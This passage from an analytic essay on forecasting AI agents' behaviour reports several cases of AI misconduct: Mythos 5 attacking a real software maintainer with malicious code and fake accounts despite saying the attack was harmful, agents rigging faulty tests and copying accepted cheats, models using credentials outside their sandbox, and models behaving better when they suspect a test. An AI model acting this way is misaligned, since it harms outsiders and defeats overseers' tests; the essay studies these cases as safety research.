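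The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as a detail of the story. The outcomes in the questionnaire were just as hypothetical, but the model had to say which one it preferred, whereas it could write a good or bad essay regardless of what the essay would fund. A utility function fitted to direct choices may therefore predict other direct choices much better than it predicts the quality of a model's work.

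Zhou and Ackerman report an earlier study that supports this. Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which causes they advised people to donate to and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone on which charity to give to is similar to answering the questions used to measure the preferences. By the same reasoning, a model that ranks the lives of some nationalities above others may write equally good essays for people of all nationalities, but might favour some of them if a hospital asked it which patient to treat first.

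## What realistic tests and incidents show about forecasting agents

A language model that runs code and uses the internet can act on its preferences, and researchers can compare what it does with what it says. An incident in July 2026 gave them a detailed case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

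### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the episode in a simulation. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the code, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of this evidence. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the task.

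After about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 statements it continued in every one of the 25 replays, where preparing an attack counted as continuing. Anyone relying on its answers would have predicted that it would stop.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect than information about who would be harmed, which hadn't changed what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

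Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap for just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

### Does this break an axiom?

None of the four axioms requires an agent to avoid what it calls harmful. Suppose that completing the task is worth 10 to an agent, that the attack has a 50% chance of achieving this, and that harming a real person lowers its utility by h. If r is the probability that the maintainer is real, attacking is worth

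5 − rh.

If h is 2, the agent attacks even when r is 1, so it can truthfully say that it will harm someone and still attack. If h is 20, it attacks only if r is below 1/4. Mythos 5's answers suggest that r was high, but they don't show what h was.

The experiment therefore shows a gap between the model's stated judgements and its actions, but not a violation of the axioms. A closer test would be to ask the model to choose between attacking and giving up in the same situation. If it chose to give up when asked but attacked when acting, no single ranking of those two outcomes would fit both choices. Some utility function would still fit if answering a question and taking an action were counted as different outcomes, but distinctions of that kind let a utility function fit any behaviour.

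The evidence of a problem with the model's beliefs is stronger. While working, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was a character invented by the test's designers. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid, and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the year really was 2026. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model also became more likely to reach this conclusion as the task went on, without evidence for it.

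Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Savage's version of expected utility theory excludes it, because it requires that an agent's probability for an event not depend on what the agent stands to gain from that event. To test for a violation, researchers could vary how useful the attack would be while keeping the evidence about the maintainer the same. AISI varied the evidence instead, so its results suggest a violation but don't establish one. The beliefs a model states when questioned may not be the ones it acts on during a task, which is a practical problem for forecasters.

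Depending on the model, 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in many runs the models may not have considered the harm.

### One accepted cheat

An agent's behaviour can also change when it sees what other agents have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed. Vaid told them not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

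When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too.

The teammate's example doesn't account for the whole difference, because Vaid had also told the teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents were given only that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw neither the statement nor any earlier work. Showing single agents a working cheat, without the statement or any sign of who wrote the cheat, raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. A forecaster who knew the 7% rate could therefore have been badly wrong even about an agent working alone.

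In a later experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the team's record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These changes don't violate transitivity, which restricts choices only when there are at least three options, because each agent here either cheats or doesn't. If cheating is the same outcome whatever teammates have done, the agents' preferences changed, and the axioms don't forbid that. If cheating with a precedent and cheating without one are different outcomes, one utility function fits both cases. Honest work could have a utility of 0, cheating with no precedent −1, and cheating after the system has accepted a cheat +1. But an agent that has only worked without a precedent has never had the option of cheating with one. Its past choices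 would fit a utility of −10 for that outcome as well as +1, so we couldn't have predicted the change from them.

We could instead keep the agents' utilities fixed and assume that their beliefs change, since an accepted cheat is evidence that cheating will go unpunished. Consistent with this, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also included an audit that reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. But a change in beliefs doesn't explain as easily why 68% still copied the cheat. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a working method.

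Data on how another model responds to the same change would have helped more than the axioms. One accepted cheat multiplied gpt-5.6-luna's odds of cheating by about 31. Applying the same factor to the other two models gives predicted cheating rates of 75% for gpt-4.1 and 86% for gpt-5.6-terra. The actual rates were 86% and 58%, so both forecasts are rough, but they are closer than the 9% and 17% we would have predicted by assuming no change.

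The method fails for models that were never seen to cheat without a precedent. A model that did not cheat in 84 runs could still have a true cheating rate of about 4%, and multiplying those odds by 31 gives a probability above 50%. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view.

The effect depended on what remained in the agent's context. When a new problem came up in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A forecaster who uses one copy of a model to predict another therefore has to know what each has seen.

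Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Redwood Research quotes an agent involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found each other's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Peer influence may therefore have been weaker than it looks.

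### From one version to the next

Developers replace models every few months, so a forecaster often has to predict a new version from tests of an old one. The table compares two kinds of behaviour in successive Claude models.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Used credentials or files from outside its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | not reported |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 39% |
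| Opus 5 | 1% | not reported |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | not reported | 3.1% |

The first column comes from 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran several times for each model. The second comes from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the tests included more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping.

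Extrapolating the change from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would have wrongly predicted the behaviour of the models that followed. In the same challenges, the rate for OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The two behaviours also changed by very different amounts between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, with the first rate falling by a factor of 200 and the second by less than half.

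Two models can also have the same rate for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. We should therefore expect GPT-5.5 to attack more often if those obstacles disappear.

A developer's overall assessment can hide large differences in a single behaviour. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour in alignment tests to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. But in AISI's challenges, the rates of one behaviour were 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. The 8% is probably too low, because Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs.

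Anthropic had seen a more specific warning sign in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In April 2026, the company described it as its best-aligned model so far, but noted that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles to completing a task. Mythos 5 also took such actions in July. After the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

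### When a model suspects a test

The later Claude models may have behaved better partly because they recognised AISI's challenges as tests of their conduct. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while its successors considered it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about what explains the improvement.

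Suppose a model breaks the rules in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, the testers will see violations in 3% of runs. They would see the same rate from a model that breaks the rules in 3% of runs whatever it suspects. If both models suspect a test in only 1% of runs in ordinary use, the first will break the rules in 59% of those ordinary runs and the second in 3%.

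The testers could limit their analysis to runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but its written reasoning may not reveal what it suspects. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, it said a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea itself in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in about 99.5% of runs. This assumes that it never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. If it recognised the test in only 90% of runs, and never attacked in those, its attack rate in the rest was about 3%, still far below 60%.

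Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Its 3.1% rate in the sandbox is therefore weaker evidence about real use than Mythos 5's 39%.

A different suspicion, that the people and websites around it are simulated, could make a model look worse than it is, because it may attack if it expects no real victims. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it received were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may overstate how often it would attack real targets. But models can also form this belief in real settings. Mythos 5 did in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the company's model expressed such beliefs in 0.76% of internal use.

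### The conditions of the tests

The measured rates also depend on where a run begins. For Mythos 5 alone they range from 21% to 100%:

| Starting point | Conduct counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of AISI's original test | Any unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs |
| After failed attempts in a simulated challenge | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% |
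| A chosen point in the record of the incident | Starting the attack on the software project | 83% |
| Just before submitting the code | Continuing the attack | 100% |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 83% comes from Anthropic's replays, which Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models started the attack in 0–13% of those replays.

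Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun, but in the simulated challenges they almost never got as far as delivering malicious code. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because they use different definitions, but predicting whether a model will start an attack is clearly different from predicting whether it will continue one.

The replays add many runs but no new situations, because they all come from one incident, which AISI chose as the most severe. AISI had also given the model internet access and switched off the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. A forecast for the released product would therefore also need to estimate how often those safeguards stop what the model attempts. All of AISI's scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, in which breaking into systems is part of the assignment, and all of Vaid's were programming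 problems with a faulty test. Neither study measured how often agents meet such situations in ordinary work.

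## What training and a model's internals add

Tests and incidents show only what a model does. Its developers also know how they trained it, and researchers with access to its weights can examine the calculations that produce its answers. Both kinds of evidence could rule out some of the utility functions that fit the model's choices equally well.

### What a training objective implies

Suppose a company trains a customer service agent by scoring each task from 0 to 1, and the agent's average score ends up within 0.001 of the best possible average. If a certain kind of task makes up a share p of training, and the agent falls short of the best score on those tasks by d on average, they add pd to its total shortfall. So pd is at most 0.001, and

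d ≤ 0.001/p.

If refund requests make up a tenth of training, the agent's shortfall on them is at most 0.01. Without knowing anything else about its goals, we can predict that it will handle similar requests almost as well as an agent that maximised the score. If a kind of task makes up only a thousandth of training, the limit is 1, which allows any behaviour.

For a similar reason, Bales expects advanced AI to be most coherent near its training environment.

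An agent trained on a wide enough range of tasks might learn to pursue some goal consistently, even in new situations, but we might not know which goal. Suppose the company's scores come from customer ratings. An agent that wants satisfied customers and one that wants high ratings may behave identically throughout training. If they later get access to the ratings database, the agent that wants high ratings edits it and the other doesn't. Both agents satisfy the axioms, so knowing that an agent is coherent outside its training environment isn't enough to predict what it will do there.

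Tracing a preference back to training can also be hard. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies which number a model picks when many would be equally valid, and leaves open how training produces even these preferences.

### How far simplicity helps

When two goals fit the training equally well, we might guess that the model learned the simpler one. Suppose we halve a goal's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. If "high ratings" takes ten fewer bits to describe than "satisfied customers", it is 1,024 times as likely.

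However, the length of a description depends on the language, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann's accounts of irrational agents. A language with a built-in term for customer satisfaction could reverse the odds. With enough data, the evidence usually outweighs the starting odds, but training data cannot do so here because both goals predict the same behaviour in every training task.

The appeal to simplicity is easier to defend if "simple" means easy for this kind of network to learn from this kind of data. Researchers could test that by training many copies of the network, giving them access to the database and counting how many edit it. The count would help predict how other systems trained in the same way would behave. But it would measure the effect of a training method, and we couldn't have predicted it from the general idea that successful agents favour simplicity.

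### Goals without limits of time or place

The broad goals that Bales describes, with no limits of time or place, would also make the utility model more informative. Suppose an agent wins one game of chess a day and will run for another thousand days unless someone switches it off tonight. It could satisfy the axioms while valuing future wins in any of three ways. If it cares only about today's game, staying on is worth nothing to it. If it values each day's win at 90% of the previous day's, staying on is worth about nine of today's wins. If it values all wins equally, staying on is worth a thousand wins, and we can predict that it will give up a lot to avoid being switched off.

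These three agents would make the same moves in a single game, so watching one game can't tell them apart. We would need to see what each gives up for different wins. An agent with an unlimited goal should give up about as much for a win in ten years as for one today, for a win on another server as for one on its own, and for its thousandth win as for its first. It should also do so while working on a task, not only when asked what it would do, since a model's answers may not predict its actions.

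Training also provides some evidence about whether an agent cares about what happens after its task ends. Suppose the score counts only what happens before then. An agent that cares about later results would sometimes sacrifice part of its score for them, and training would tend to remove that behaviour. But if nothing the agent does during training can affect later results, a goal with no time limit doesn't lower its score, and we can't tell from the scores whether it has one.

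*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrower trait, patience about money. Psychologists often assume that a reward of r dollars in t days is worth r/(1 + kt) today. The value of k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models, so $100 in a year's time is worth about $17 today to people and more than $35 to the models. But the models' patience was unstable. Reasoning in writing made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards immediate rewards and one with 8 billion unusually patient.

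In another experiment, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could pay out in time. A version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning still chose the larger sum about half the time, because it mostly chose by the position of the options in the prompt. Someone who saw only some of those answers might have concluded that it had very long-term goals. Among the 30 models, only Anthropic's Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three OpenAI models chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time under these deadlines.

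### Token scores as utilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the scores for "A" and "B" are u_A and u_B, the odds that it writes A are

P(A)/P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this is exactly how an agent would choose if it added random noise of a particular kind to the utility of each option and took the highest total. Economists have to estimate such utilities from people's choices. With a language model, researchers can read them off.

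The proof applies to any model that selects tokens this way, including one that always answers "A", so on its own it does not rule out any behaviour. The same is true of the proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The scores become informative when researchers compare them across prompts.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token. For seven models with downloadable weights, the researchers read the scores directly. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly relied on repeated answers. They ran six tests, on each of which a perfect model would score 1:

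| Test | What a perfect model does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answers | Answers only with a listed label | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favours X over Z if it favours X over Y and Y over Z | 0.857 | 1.000 |
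| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds when a clearly worse third option appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Of Buchanan and Foster's tests, only the one for transitivity matches one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They call the first test "completeness", but a model with gaps in its preferences could still pass it by picking a label. Their continuity test varies a portfolio's return and risk, whereas the continuity axiom is about probabilities in a lottery.

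The lowest transitivity score, from Claude 4.5 Haiku, is well above the 0.5 that a model choosing at random would get. The test was fairly easy, though, because in a third of the pairs one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The researchers also averaged each pair over both orders, which removes the effect of position.

Before that correction, the order of the two portfolios mattered a good deal. When the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier, order decided the seven open models' choice 14% of the time, meaning that they picked the same position in both orders. This share rose to 42% when the portfolios had about the same fitted utility, and fell to zero when one was better on both return and risk. We therefore need to know the order of the options to forecast a close choice.

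The scores for irrelevant alternatives look worse than they are. A score of s on a single comparison means the third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 2/s − 1. The factor is about 15 for Gemma 4, which had the lowest score, and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest. But Gemma 4 also had much stronger preferences. The third option matters when the model likes the first two about equally, but if the odds fall from a million to one to 65,000 to one, the model will still almost certainly make the same choice.

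### Estimating and installing an attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a formula for utility to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose portfolio A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30. A model prefers A if β is above 4/864, or about 0.0046. We would therefore predict that GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, will choose A and that GPT-4o mini, with 0.004, will choose B. As with people, the forecast comes from the parameter value, and transitivity alone couldn't have told the two models apart.

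The formula explained 89–98% of the variation in the open models' scores on the portfolios chosen for the estimates, but only 48–71% on randomly chosen ones. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers had selected pairs with large differences, which are easier to explain.

Rewording the question was a bigger problem. When the prompt listed the portfolios in a compact format, Ministral 3's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, enough to change our forecast from A to B. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell by a factor of 60, to almost zero, while Gemma 4's hardly changed. Letting models reason before answering also changed the estimates, and it increased the effect of position in all four models tested. A measured attitude to risk may therefore be specific to the combination of model and prompt.

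Buchanan and Foster also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β. On new pairs of portfolios, they measured a β of 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster report that they fall inside. The match is still close enough for most forecasts. The training also rewarded the models for ignoring position and irrelevant options. After training, both models gave identical portfolios almost equal probability, but only the model with the lower target got better at ignoring irrelevant options, with its score on that test rising from 0.92 to 0.95 while the other model's fell to 0.80.

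This is the clearest case of a known training objective supplying a utility function. It is also a favourable case, because the test choices were new but stayed within the range of the training and had the same subject and format. The training portfolios had returns of up to 26% and standard deviations of up to 80, while the test portfolios went only up to 18% and 55.

### From one token to a long task

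Buchanan and Foster limit their conclusions to the preference a model has when it answers immediately. In a long task, an agent writes thousands of tokens, and most of the model's scores rank words rather than outcomes. To find how strongly the agent favours one outcome, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it.

A strong preference at each step can also produce a weak one overall. Suppose an agent has 20 opportunities to abandon a task, and each time the score for continuing is 3 points higher than the score for stopping. At a temperature of 1, it has a 95% chance of continuing each time, but only a 38% chance of continuing all 20 times. The scores will probably change too, because they depend on everything the agent has read and written so far. For both reasons, we couldn't predict how the task ends from the first score alone.

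### Preferences in a model's activations

Researchers can look further inside a network, at its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to the token scores. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict each task's utility from the model's activations as it processed the task. The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks not used to train the probe, and 0.83 and 0.87 on topics not used to train it.

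In Gemma, the researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, which moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This experiment gives better evidence than a correlation would that the model uses something like the fitted utility when it chooses.

The probe's readings changed with the persona. When a prompt told Gemma to act as an evil character, its utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant. A probe trained only on the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. That correlation is weak but positive, whereas predictions from a questionnaire answered by the assistant would have been negatively correlated with the evil character's utilities. Activations may therefore help most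 when a forecaster doesn't know which persona is active.

Information in a network needn't control what the network does. In Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could best read whether an answer favoured the short or long term at layer 26, with 99% accuracy. They changed the preference more effectively at layers 19 to 22, where they raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of up to 3.4. The model also represented time horizons from seconds to centuries, yet failed the test with deadlines.

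### What competence reveals

We may also know how well an agent performs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach many varied goals must contain a model of its environment, which we can recover from its choices. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Given any goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The proof doesn't assume that the agent satisfies any rationality axiom.

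Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with an unknown probability P. We give it a choice of two goals: go left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or go right first and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier result. If it goes right when k is 65 and left when k is 75, P is probably about 0.7. Similar questions about every action in every state give us a full model of the environment, with an error in each probability of at most

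√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07, and longer goals reduce this limit. For an event with a probability of 0.001, however, the limit is about 0.005, so even a competent agent like the robot might treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible or as several times likelier than it is.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect at goals with a single immediate step needn't have a world model. They tested their method for recovering world models in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly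 at random and can't see their whole environment, and requires competence at fewer goals. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a similar result for partly visible environments that researchers can reset.

If an agent's choices are consistent with Savage's axioms, we can infer that some beliefs and some utility function fit them, but the beliefs may have nothing to do with the world. As Richens and colleagues note, we may be able to fit both to an agent that acts at random. We can infer from an agent's competence that its choices contain roughly accurate information about the world, but not what it wants, because the theorem takes its goals as given.

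Knowing an agent's beliefs still helps. Consider again the agent that leaves its umbrella at home, where carrying the umbrella costs 1, getting wet costs L and the probability of rain is p. From that choice, we know only that pL is below 1. If the agent's competence at other tasks shows that it puts p at 0.85 or more, L must be below about 1.2, so we can rule out that it hates getting wet. This works only for beliefs about situations where the agent has shown competence. Bellot and colleagues' medical AI was perfectly competent with its usual patients, but we still couldn't tell what it believed about the new drug.

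Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent only by the standards of its own beliefs, which may be false. The same method then recovers those beliefs. This assumption is a kind of consistency. It is weaker than Savage's in that the agent needn't rank all its options, but it yields more because we know the agent's goals.

### Ranking the evidence

The training score narrows a forecast most for tasks that were common in training, where arithmetic limits how far the agent can fall short. Buchanan and Foster's trained models show that a chosen utility function can carry over to new choices of the same kind, but the evidence covers only one small model.

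Token scores come second. They give exact odds for a particular prompt, and a fitted β predicts many other choices between portfolios, but in some models a change of wording can make the forecast wrong. Activations come third. They cover a wider range of tasks and partly follow changes of persona, but Gilg and colleagues studied only two large models and demonstrated control over choices in just one of them.

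Competence ranks fourth because it narrows down what an agent may believe but not what its goals may be. It has the strongest support of all, a proof that others have extended, but the proof and its extensions cover only environments much simpler than the ones AI agents work in.

Simplicity ranks last, at least until someone measures which goals a given training method favours. Evidence that a system had goals without limits would change the ranking, because it would bear directly on whether the system will gather resources or resist being switched off. The closest measurement covered here is of how patient a system is about money, and the result depended on the prompt.
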